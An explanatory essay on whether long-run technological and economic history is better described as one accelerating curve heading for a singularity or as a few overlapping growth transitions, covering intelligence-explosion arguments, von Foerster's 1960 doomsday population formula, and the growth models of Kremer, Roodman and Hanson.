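# Singularity or overlapping transitions: how to describe large technological change in history

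## What the two descriptions claim and how to tell them apart

The ways people grew food, moved goods and found fuel changed slowly for most of recorded history, then changed a great deal over the last few centuries. Economists, historians, mathematicians and science-fiction authors have all tried to describe the whole pattern, and two descriptions dominate. In the first, technological history is a single process that keeps speeding up and heads for a *singularity*, a word borrowed from mathematics. Most writers who hold this view put the singularity in the future, though a few think it has already happened. In the second, technological history is a set of *overlapping transitions* rather than one process. These include industrialisation, the growth of global trade, the move to fossil fuels and the spread of the internet. Each had its own start, speed and end, but they ran at the same time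 and affected one another.

The choice between the two descriptions also affects what to expect from future growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a long online post about premodern growth, addresses whether the economic growth rate over the next several centuries will stay steady, rise radically or fall back towards zero. Runaway growth would continue the old pattern if growth has been accelerating all along, but it would need a new cause if the past consists of a few separate transitions.

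### Three meanings of "singularity"

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "singularity" and complained that writers conflate them. Most arguments about history use three of these meanings: a curve that reaches infinity, a machine intelligence that improves itself, and a change so deep that earlier life can't be used to predict what follows.

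A *mathematical singularity* is a date at which a fitted growth curve reaches infinity. Hardly anybody expects population or output to become infinite. Sandberg includes "infinite progress" among his nine meanings but adds that few writers, if any, find it plausible. An infinity in an equation normally means that the equation must have stopped holding by that date. Newton's theory of gravity also has infinities, since the pull between two points grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks to nothing, but the theory still works for planets. Sandberg makes this comparison because he sees people mistakenly dismiss the whole idea of a technological singularity on the ground that infinities are unphysical.

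An *intelligence explosion* is a mechanism in which machines design better machines. The classic statement is by the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that writers who quote him often omit.

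The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that there will be AI of human level, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each step holds unless a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The argument depends most on the last step, an explosion that requires gains to hold up from one generation to the next. If each machine beat the one before it by 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, even an infinite line of machines would end up only about 21 per cent above its starting point.

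The idea of a deep break is older than Good's paper. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living in the ways familiar to them. The remark does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than just growing to infinity. That meaning would suit a claim about unpredictability, but Ulam was paraphrasing, and von Neumann may not have chosen the word "essential".

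In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) attributed the break to greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected within thirty years through computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or improved human biology. He called its arrival a point where "our models must be discarded". He considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, accelerating technology would produce a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to have only normal progress in mind. Others describe a break that doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. The statistician Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued, half in jest, that the singularity was the industrial revolution.

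These meanings can conflict. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity writers into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The strong version of the accelerating-change view is that technology follows smooth curves, so people can forecast it. The event-horizon view, which Chalmers associates with Vinge, is that nobody can foresee what lies past a certain point. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why the curves stay reliable until the point where every model fails. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, notes that people have used the word "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

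*Technological singularity* usually means a change, generally attributed to machines surpassing human intelligence, after which earlier experience is no guide. It does not require anything to become infinite. The *singularity thesis* is the claim that such a change is coming, often with a predicted date.

### Growth curves in small numbers

*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. At 1 per cent a year, a quantity of any size doubles about every 70 years. In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rate rises with size, so doubling times shrink. If the doublings take 1,000 years, then 500, then 250 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

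| Size, starting from 1 | Year reached if every doubling takes 1,000 years | Year reached if each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 1,750 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 1,998 |
| 1,048,576 | 20,000 | 17 hours short of 2,000 |

Chalmers applies the same arithmetic to machines. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but Chalmers argues that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so speed and intelligence could still go far past ours.

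How strongly does the rate have to depend on size? In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a commenter who had fitted such curves to world output wrote the relation as

growth rate = s × (size)^B

where s is a constant. With B = 0 the size drops out and growth is exponential. With B = 1 the rate doubles whenever the size doubles, which gives the halving in the table. The commenter's point was that every value of B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date, so the question for history is whether B exceeds zero and not whether it equals one. The arithmetic bears this out, but the date moves a long way. Start again with a first doubling of 1,000 years: B = 1 gives infinity after 2,000 years, B = 0.5 after about 3,400, and B = 0.1 after about 14,900. A very small B is a mathematical singularity without much practical interest.

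Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point every century, for example, the quantity is still finite on every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a coming technological singularity, describes growth of this kind. In his formula, as Sandberg sets it out, the growth rate itself grows, but the quantity never becomes infinite. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because he thought infinite information unlikely.

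*S-shaped* (or logistic) growth starts out like exponential growth, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the equation Sandberg gives, X′ = r(K − X)X, the rate of increase depends on both the current level, X, and the distance left to the ceiling, K. If 1 household in 100 owns a new device and the ratio of owners to non-owners doubles every year, the percentage of owners in successive years is roughly 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. The first three or four numbers can't be distinguished from exponential growth. Economists call a plot like this a *diffusion curve*.

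That ambiguity has led to at least one open dispute. The forecaster Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from various sources and found that one large S-curve, with the present near its midpoint, best fit the growth of complexity. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade. Sandberg distrusts this kind of evidence in general. He argues that lists of turning points get denser towards the present partly because recent records are better and recent events look more dramatic to us.

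A total can also have a different shape from its parts. Sandberg reports that Meyer and Vallée found faster-than-exponential growth, probably hyperbolic, in fields such as power, manufacturing and speed, and that each curve was made up of smaller S-curves for individual technologies. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) links hyperbolic growth to combinatorial innovation, in which new things come from combinations of existing ones. One of its aims is to distinguish systems that look alike but have different underlying processes.

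### Overlapping transitions and the single step change

People often confuse both descriptions with a third, the *step change*, which is a one-off move from one steady growth rate to a higher one. If an economy's growth rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent a year, for example, its doubling time falls from about 700 years to 35. This differs from a singularity because growth then stays at 2 per cent, which does not imply a date at which output becomes infinite. People who live through the change may still feel that the world they knew has ended, and understandably call it a singularity. A step change also differs from overlapping transitions because it happens once and everything important changes together.

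The idea of overlapping transitions also has a weakness: historians can choose how many transitions to count. One participant in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* favoured abrupt shifts because he could tell a concrete causal story about each. Another warned him not to have too many stories, "or it starts to get continuous again". The sum of hundreds of small, overlapping S-curves looks like one continuous process, so the description makes a distinct claim only if a few transitions are large enough to stand out and to be dated separately.

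### What each description leads one to expect

| Record | Technological singularity | Overlapping transitions | Single step change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Keeps rising, and doublings keep getting shorter | Rises and falls at different dates in different places and industries | Steady, then one rise, then steady again |
| Old techniques | Disappear quickly, because the new ones win everywhere | Last for decades or longer beside the new ones, and may even grow with them | Lose ground during the step, then hold a small, stable share |
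| Onset across regions and sectors | Close to simultaneous | Staggered, with long gaps between leaders and followers | One date, or a narrow band of dates |
| Human work | Machines take skilled tasks as well as routine ones, and no new occupations absorb the people displaced | Some occupations shrink while others grow, each on its own timetable | One period of displacement, then a new and stable mix of occupations |

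The growth row of the singularity column comes from the idea of an accelerating curve. The other three rows come from the idea of a deep break, and somebody who believes only in the curve need not accept them. Kurzweil accepted something like them. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity* quotes his 2005 definition, in which human life will be "irreversibly transformed", and stresses that this means disruption of every part of life at once, well beyond transitions in particular areas. On work, Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs until truly productive work belonged to a small and shrinking elite and "true technological unemployment" finally arrived. He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Improvements in computer hardware would level off in an S-curve because nobody could automate the design work, and a golden age would follow that was also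 an end of progress.

Onset dates look like the most useful row, since they would be close together under either a singularity or a step change. According to the commenter who proposed the growth equation, the post gathers radiocarbon research suggesting that the agricultural revolution, like the industrial one, brought separate accelerations in different regions. Staggered dates of that kind are early evidence against a single worldwide break in the past.

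Overlapping transitions in the past are much weaker evidence against a future singularity than against a past one. Sandberg grants that historical data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because the mechanism has not started yet. Past records can test whether growth has been one accelerating process and whether a break has already happened. Someone who believes in the singularity thesis only because of Good's argument can accept every transition that historians find.

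Curve fitting can also mislead, as the same commenter explained. Any curve "fits" a series if the analyst attributes every discrepancy to error. A pattern in the errors shows that the curve is wrong. For example, if an S-curve has population leveling off after 1950 but population keeps climbing, every error after 1950 falls on the same side, and the model has the wrong shape however close it looks on the chart.

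### Why "sudden" depends on the time scale and the unit

Much of the disagreement about whether a change was sudden comes from how people have plotted it. A change that takes 80 years fills less than 1 per cent of the width of a chart covering 10,000 years, so it looks nearly vertical. On a 200-year chart, the same change fills two-fifths of the width and looks gradual. For people living through it, the change lasts longer than a working life. The spacing of the data matters too. If two estimates are 500 years apart, they can't show whether the change between them took ten years or all 500.

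Some writers therefore judge the speed of a change against the growth rate that preceded it. In Sandberg's account of the economist Robin Hanson's work on *growth modes* (periods, such as the farming era, that each have a roughly constant growth rate), a shift between modes is rapid if it takes less time than output previously took to double. If output had been doubling about every 900 years, a shift that took three centuries would count as rapid, even though about a dozen generations would have lived through it.

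Whether a change looks abrupt or gradual depends as much on the unit of analysis as on the time scale. A household gets electricity in one afternoon, while the national share of households with electricity rises along an S-curve for years.

The reverse can also happen. Imagine an industry that makes up 1 per cent of an economy and doubles every decade, while the other 99 per cent does not grow at all. Total output at ten-year intervals is 100, 101, 103, 107, 115, 131, 163, 227 and 355. It grows by about 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39 and 56 per cent per decade, the same figures as for the household device, because the industry's share of the economy follows the same S-curve. The growth rate of each part stays constant throughout. An economist who had only the first few totals would see overall growth roughly double every decade and might suspect a runaway. With another century of data, the rate would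 level off near the industry's own 100 per cent per decade, and the episode would look like a step change.

A commenter on the post on premodern growth suggests that world output probably appears to jump because a small group grows faster than everyone else for a long time before it is big enough to noticeably affect the total. He thinks the same could happen with AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about 10 points a year or two later.

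Yudkowsky has proposed a version for intelligence, which Sandberg restates as a simple model. In the model, machine ability rises linearly from a very low level while human ability stays constant. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences well below it, so machines seem to make little progress for decades and then quickly pass the whole human range.

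## World population and output read as a single accelerating curve

The main statistical case for one accelerating process comes from estimates of past world population and output. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years each. Few people dispute that growth sped up a great deal in between, but there is disagreement about whether one equation describes the whole rise and whether that equation still holds.

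### The equation and its end date

The equation is the one from the discussion of premodern growth, in which the growth rate equals s × (size)^B. Written for the yearly increase instead of the percentage rate, it becomes

y′ = s · y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population or the economy and y′ is the amount it gains in a year.

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow y^(−B) instead of y. This quantity gets smaller as y gets bigger, and it loses the same amount, s × B, every year:

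y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

Here y₀ is the starting size and t is the number of years since the start. For every B above zero, y^(−B) falls by a fixed amount each year, so it reaches zero at a finite date, t = y₀^(−B) / (sB), when y becomes infinite. At B = 0, y^(−B) always equals 1, so it never reaches zero.

The number of years left until that date equals 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would have 50 years left if B were 1, and about 91 years if B were 0.55.

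Roodman estimates an exponent of 0.55 for world output, so each time output doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling therefore takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next four take about 683, 467, 319 and 218 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3,155 years. After ten doublings, output has grown about a thousandfold, and about 70 of the 3,155 years remain.

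A positive B also implies that contact between populations speeds up growth. Suppose two populations of equal size have no contact and each grows at 1 per cent a year. If growth is exponential, their combined total grows at 1 per cent whether or not they meet. If B is above zero, meeting multiplies their growth rate by 2^B. Anyone who proposes the equation therefore needs to explain how having more people in contact speeds up growth.

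### The doomsday formula of 1960

In November 1960, *Science* published an article by Heinz von Foerster, an expert in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They predicted that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Their explanation was cooperation. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and form what the three called coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards of its environment. To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, left the 1958 figure out of the calculation, and fitted a curve to the rest:

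population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. The population therefore doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. The corresponding value of B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The curve's root-mean-square error against the estimates was about 7 per cent.

The precise day was partly showmanship, since the end date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The .87 in 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes. Roodman suspects that the three chose the end date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants around it, because fitting all of them together would have been hard in the age of the slide rule.

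The table shows the formula's results for the middle of each year beside commonly cited population figures. Most of those figures come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the last two come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
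|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 1600 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.89 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.81 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.56 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.72 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.76 |
| 2022 | 8 | 42 |
| October 2026 | 8.3 | about 2,000 |

For about three decades after 1960, the real population was larger than the formula predicted, but it fell below the prediction in the early 1990s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), adapted from an article in The Conversation by the historian Alan MacEachern, dates the drop to around 1993 and adds that until then the formula had done better than most demographers. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* still had population ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994.

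This long run of success was partly an illusion, because growth rates had begun to fall much earlier. IBTimes UK puts the peak at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The formula implied only about 1.6 per cent for that year, so the real population was growing faster than the doomsday curve just as its growth began to slow. The total did not fall below the curve for another thirty years. The growth rate is therefore a better check on this kind of forecast than the total, which can match the curve long after the underlying process has changed.

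The formula also has a problem at the other end of the table, where it gives less than a third of the 300 million people that Johansen and Sornette cite for the year 0. An error of that size in one of 24 estimates would by itself raise the average error to about 14 per cent, twice what the three reported, so they must have used a much lower figure for antiquity. By their own calculation, the formula also puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far longer than the age of the universe.

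MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found a mixture of seriousness and joking behind the forecast. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, and an early draft had humanity "choke" to death before he and his students decided that people would be "squeezed" instead. He also wrote a withering reply to a letter that he took for criticism, then had to rewrite it at the last minute when he learned that the letter was a joke. But the forecast was conditional. According to the subtitle, population will approach infinity if it grows as it had grown for two millennia, and the article recommends cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, so the failure of the forecast does not show that the curve was wrong about the past.

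### How more people could mean faster growth

Cooperation was only a loose explanation. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact one in 1993. His model, which Roodman summarises and builds on, has two links.

The first link is that more people can produce more ideas. A population twice as large has about twice as many potential inventors, and one person's invention can benefit everybody. Any number of farmers, for example, can use a better way of growing rice without using it up. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit all.

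The second link is that new ideas increase population. Kremer assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that any gain in food supply leads to more births or fewer deaths until income per person returns to its old level. Land is fixed, so a population can grow only if its technology improves.

If technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and population grows in step with technology, then the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the equation with B = 1. Kremer estimated B from population figures reaching back a million years and got 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112.

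Kremer's estimate is good evidence that larger populations grew faster for most of history. But its data end in 1960, which Roodman calls the cusp of the global fertility decline, so they leave out the period that would test the second link most severely.

The argument about ideas also does not require a finite end date. Kremer adapted an earlier model by Lee (1988), in which population and technology also reinforce each other but population never reaches infinity. In Kremer's version, each doubling of the population multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. In Lee's, put simply, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, so the doubling times run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Both versions have accelerating growth and the same story about inventors, so a historian can accept that story without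 accepting a singularity.

### Later data and later dates

Johansen and Sornette revisited the question with forty more years of data, adding world output and stock-market indices to population. They also found faster-than-exponential growth. Their preferred date for the singularity was 2052, plus or minus 10 years, for both population and the economic series.

The data only loosely constrain that date. They first plotted world population against the time remaining until a chosen date, on logarithmic axes, where a hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line. The three dates they tried, 2030, 2040 and 2050, all captured the acceleration, but later dates fit recent centuries better and earlier dates fit the distant past better. When they used a computer to find the best-fitting date, it came out as 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index. They considered those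 dates unreliable and added waves to the curve that get shorter as the singularity approaches, a pattern known from physical systems such as materials about to break. Adding waves improves the fit to almost any irregular series, so the narrower margin of error is justified only if the waves are real.

| Work | Data | B | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and his students (1960) | Population, 24 estimates over 2,000 years | 1.01 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
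| Kremer (1993) | Population, one million years ago to 1960 | 1.22 | none cited |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population, 0 to 1998 | about 0.53 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, curve with waves | Population and economic series | – | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | median 2047 |

The 0.53 follows from the exponent that Johansen and Sornette fitted. It is about half of what von Foerster and his students found for the same quantity, and the end date is about fifty years later, well outside their margin of error. Adding forty years of data would not change a constant of nature that much. The most likely reason for the change is that the slowdown in growth had begun to affect the curve.

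Johansen and Sornette interpreted a singularity in a fitted curve as a change of regime, like the abrupt change in a physical system at a critical point, and did not expect an infinite population. They dated the peak in the population growth rate to 1970, at 2.1 per cent a year, and interpreted it as the first sign that the world was entering the transition. The peak came about 80 years before 2052, a gap equal to only 4 per cent of the period they studied. This is a reasonable use of the mathematics, but it makes the claim hard to test, because they took the end of acceleration as confirmation that a singularity lay ahead, when continued acceleration would also have confirmed it. Nearly all the growth on a hyperbolic curve comes in those last 80 years, and population has not followed that part of the curve.

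Ron Nielsen, who fits hyperbolas to historical population and output, takes the single-curve view furthest. He claims that there was no take-off from stagnation to growth. A hyperbola's growth rate rises smoothly and no date on it is special, although the curve looks flat for centuries and then nearly vertical. He tests his claim by plotting 1 divided by the size. If B = 1, the result is a straight falling line, as the solution above shows, and a take-off would appear as a bend.

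The population figures in the first table allow a rough version of this test. One divided by the population in billions fell by about 0.10 per century between the years 0 and 1600, 0.33 per century from 1600 to 1804, 0.41 from 1804 to 1927, and 0.51 from 1927 to 1960. The line bends most sharply around 1600 and keeps getting steeper. The bend around 1600 depends on a population figure for the year 0 that nobody can check well, but the later steepening does not. After 1974 the line flattens, to about 0.18 per century between 1999 and 2022. As a hyperbola implies, population growth had no single starting date around 1800, but one hyperbola with B = 1 does not fit these figures.

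### Roodman's random histories

All of these fits treat history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it. Roodman's objection is that accidents in history have consequences. If an epidemic delays an invention by a thousand years, everything that depends on the invention arrives late too. He therefore built the accidents into the growth process itself. In an informal version of his equation,

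growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + ε

where Y is gross world product, δ covers steady gains or losses such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock at every moment. The model produces many possible histories from one starting point, and the real one is a single draw. In one, he writes, people invent the wheel a thousand years early, and in another they never do.

He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BCE and got B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories with a known B. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method Kremer used. Starting from the 2019 level of output, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, and its probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

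That last number is conditional on the model, which assumes that one equation, with the same constants, governed the whole period from the first farmers to 2019 and will continue to do so. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. A well-calibrated model would put only about a fifth of them there, so this one probably overstates how random history has been. Roodman acknowledges that he chose the form of the random term partly for mathematical convenience and that it may misjudge the size of the shocks. He also concedes that a model with one variable may not reproduce both the millennia in which income per person barely grew and the recent centuries in which it grew quickly.

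The model also implies faster growth than the world economy has had recently. Leaving shocks and depreciation aside, a curve with B = 0.55 that ends in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. If the economy was instead doubling every 19 years, it was growing at about 3.7 per cent a year, and the same equation puts the end date about 49 years later, around 2068. Any further slowdown would push that date later. The median year of 2047 therefore depends on recent growth being unusually slow and soon returning to the curve.

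Roodman does not forecast infinite output, which he says would violate the laws of physics. He calls the projection an "outside view", meaning a forecast from the general record, and compares it with an "inside view" based on what people know about the present case. The inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. He thinks each view should temper the other. Output might rise enormously without becoming infinite, most plausibly because of AI. It might also collapse if economic activity destroys something it depends on. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

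Roodman supports this with a theoretical model in which technology, capital, population and skills all depend on output. Economies in the model almost never settle into steady growth, and instead shrink or explode. In two simulations, he started population at 1 and set the other three inputs to 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy barely changed for a long time and then exploded around 1800, a date he had picked the starting value to match. The second never escaped poverty. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that something in them, usually population or technology, grows steadily by itself. Roodman therefore thinks the steady growth of rich countries needs more explanation than the acceleration does. His argument is strong against the view that steady growth is a law, but weaker as a reason to expect an explosion, since the steady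 growth happened whether or not economists can explain it.

### Why growth slowed after 1960, and whether the pattern is over

World population has grown in nearly a straight line for half a century. It took 14 years to go from 3 to 4 billion, 13 years to reach 5 billion, 12 to reach 6 billion, and another 23 to reach 8 billion. Adding the same number of people every year lowers the percentage growth rate, so population growth has become slower than exponential as well as slower than hyperbolic.

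Population growth slowed because women had fewer children. The average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the earlier boom happened because more children survived, thanks to sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs, and not because people were having many more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Contraception, women's education and paid work, and the move from farms to cities also lowered birth rates.

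If Spears is right, the great rise in population was a transition with a beginning and an end. Death rates fell first, birth rates followed, and the population grew quickly in between. This explains the peak, which the hyperbolic equation can't. It does not explain the slow acceleration in the centuries before modern medicine, which Kremer's model explains better.

The slowdown breaks the second link in that model. Better technology still raises output, but people now take the gains as higher incomes instead of larger families. The economist Oded Galor, whose view Roodman adopts in his model, argues that technology itself caused this change, because as work came to need more skill, parents had fewer children and put more into educating each one. On this account, the accelerating process brought about its own end without any outside interruption.

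Some writers conclude that the pattern has ended. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Spears is harsher, saying there was never any reason, even in 1960, to expect growth to continue at that speed. According to IBTimes UK, the United Nations projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. If ideas come from people, a shrinking population would eventually mean fewer new ideas.

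Others see the slowdown as an interruption. The blogger Scott Alexander described it as a cancelled singularity in an essay he labelled "very speculative" (released in audio by SSC Podcast, 2019). Roodman cannot rule out that steady growth is "a temporary, century-scale deviation" from the older pattern. The two sides can agree on the population data and still disagree about whether only people can produce ideas. Until now, getting more inventors has required raising more people, but the feedback loop between output and ideas would resume if richer societies could turn their output into machines that do research.

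The American record makes it harder to date the interruption to the 1960s. Income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Growth in income per person was therefore not accelerating in the country closest to the technological frontier during the 140 years before world population growth peaked. World output still accelerated over those years, which suggests that much of the acceleration came from population growth and from more countries beginning to industrialise.

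## The same world series read as a few overlapping growth modes

Income per person in the United States can grow steadily while world output accelerates, because a total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of it. The fastest-growing part gains share every year, so the average moves towards its rate.

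### Acceleration without a singularity

A hypothetical economy has an old sector of size 99 that grows at 0.5 per cent a year and a new sector of size 1 that grows at 5 per cent. Both rates are constant and compound continuously.

| Year | Old sector | New sector | New sector's share | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 0.55% |
| 50 | 127 | 12 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 163 | 148 | 48% | 2.6% |
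| 150 | 210 | 1,808 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 269 | 22,026 | 99% | 4.9% |

The economy's growth rate rises almost fivefold in the first century, then levels off just under 5 per cent. Output never becomes infinite, but the totals can suggest that it will. Between years 50 and 100, the economy becomes 2.2 times as large and its growth rate triples. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to those changes gives B = 1.35 and infinite output in about year 128, when the economy is actually growing at 3.9 per cent.

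A sector's small share of output can also hide its progress. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in the year 1300 would barely have moved total output, because most of the economy was farming. Farming and manufacturing have since become so productive that they make up only a small part of rich economies, so further gains there barely show either. Unlike the new sector in the example, a fast-improving sector does not always come to dominate total output.

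### Hanson's three or four modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, applied this arithmetic to two million years of history. Roodman notes in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a span. Most of Hanson's numbers came from DeLong (1998), who estimated past income per person as a linear function of the population growth rate and combined it with estimates of past population. Hanson used this series back to 10,000 BC. For earlier times he used two newer population figures, about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 estimates.

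He fitted two kinds of curve. One adds up four exponentials, each with its own constant rate. The other combines three exponentials through a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

total = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

The power a sets how quickly the new mode takes over. At a = 1 the formula is plain addition, as in the two-sector example. When a is very large, the total switches almost instantly to whichever mode is bigger, and as a approaches 0 the switch becomes arbitrarily slow. The modes compete if a is above 1 and help each other if it is below 1.

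The December 2000 version describes both kinds of fit. The figures in this table come from Hanson's draft of May 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Began to dominate | Doubling time, CES | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear meaning | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
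| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent and the CES curve 1.7 per cent. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison is biased towards the growth modes, because each of Hanson's curves has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, whether or not it describes the real process.

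Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which he attributes to the two ways of life competing for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, his estimate is only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming in return.

With these values in the CES formula, farming's weight in total growth rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 2,400 years, and industry's does so over about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230. The transition to farming is called "sharp" and the transition to industry "gradual", even though the first takes much longer, because each is measured against the doubling time of the economy before it. The 2,400 years are only about 1 per cent of the hunting economy's doubling time, while the 430 years are nearly half of farming's.

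Even after the sharp transition, foraging and farming existed side by side for a very long time. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, a chapter on early economies, describes cereal growers at Abu Hureyra, a prehistoric settlement in Syria, when almost everyone else still hunted and gathered. Foraging societies lasted until quite recently in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia, in all of Australia and in the Arctic.

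Hanson reasons that a new growth mode should already be growing at its later speed while it is still too small to affect total output. He therefore looked for things that doubled every 6 to 15 years long before the world economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He suggests, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode is a scientific one, in which networks of specialists spread knowledge faster than seeds and tools had spread before. He also warns that most fast-growing activities are not new modes, because they slow down once they reach the limits of the whole economy.

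Hanson ran one proper test in the May draft. Fitted only to the data up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in the series. The CES curve, which he prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise because it put the arrival of industry in 2060. The four-exponential result is impressive, although Hanson had settled on four exponentials after seeing the whole series. It also depends on an adjustment by DeLong, who added a fourfold increase in output per person since 1800 to allow for goods that did not exist then. DeLong admits he chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily". Spread evenly over two centuries, it accounts for about one of the five doublings in output between 1900 and 2000.

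The CES curve does badly on a further test, the years after 2000. It predicts that growth would be about 5.5 per cent a year at its 2020 crossover, the average of the farming and industrial rates, and would then climb towards 11 per cent. World output grew by about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, or perhaps 4.4 per cent with an allowance like DeLong's for new goods. The four exponentials level off at about 4.7 per cent, which is closer. Neither curve can produce a slowdown, because the faster mode always gains weight.

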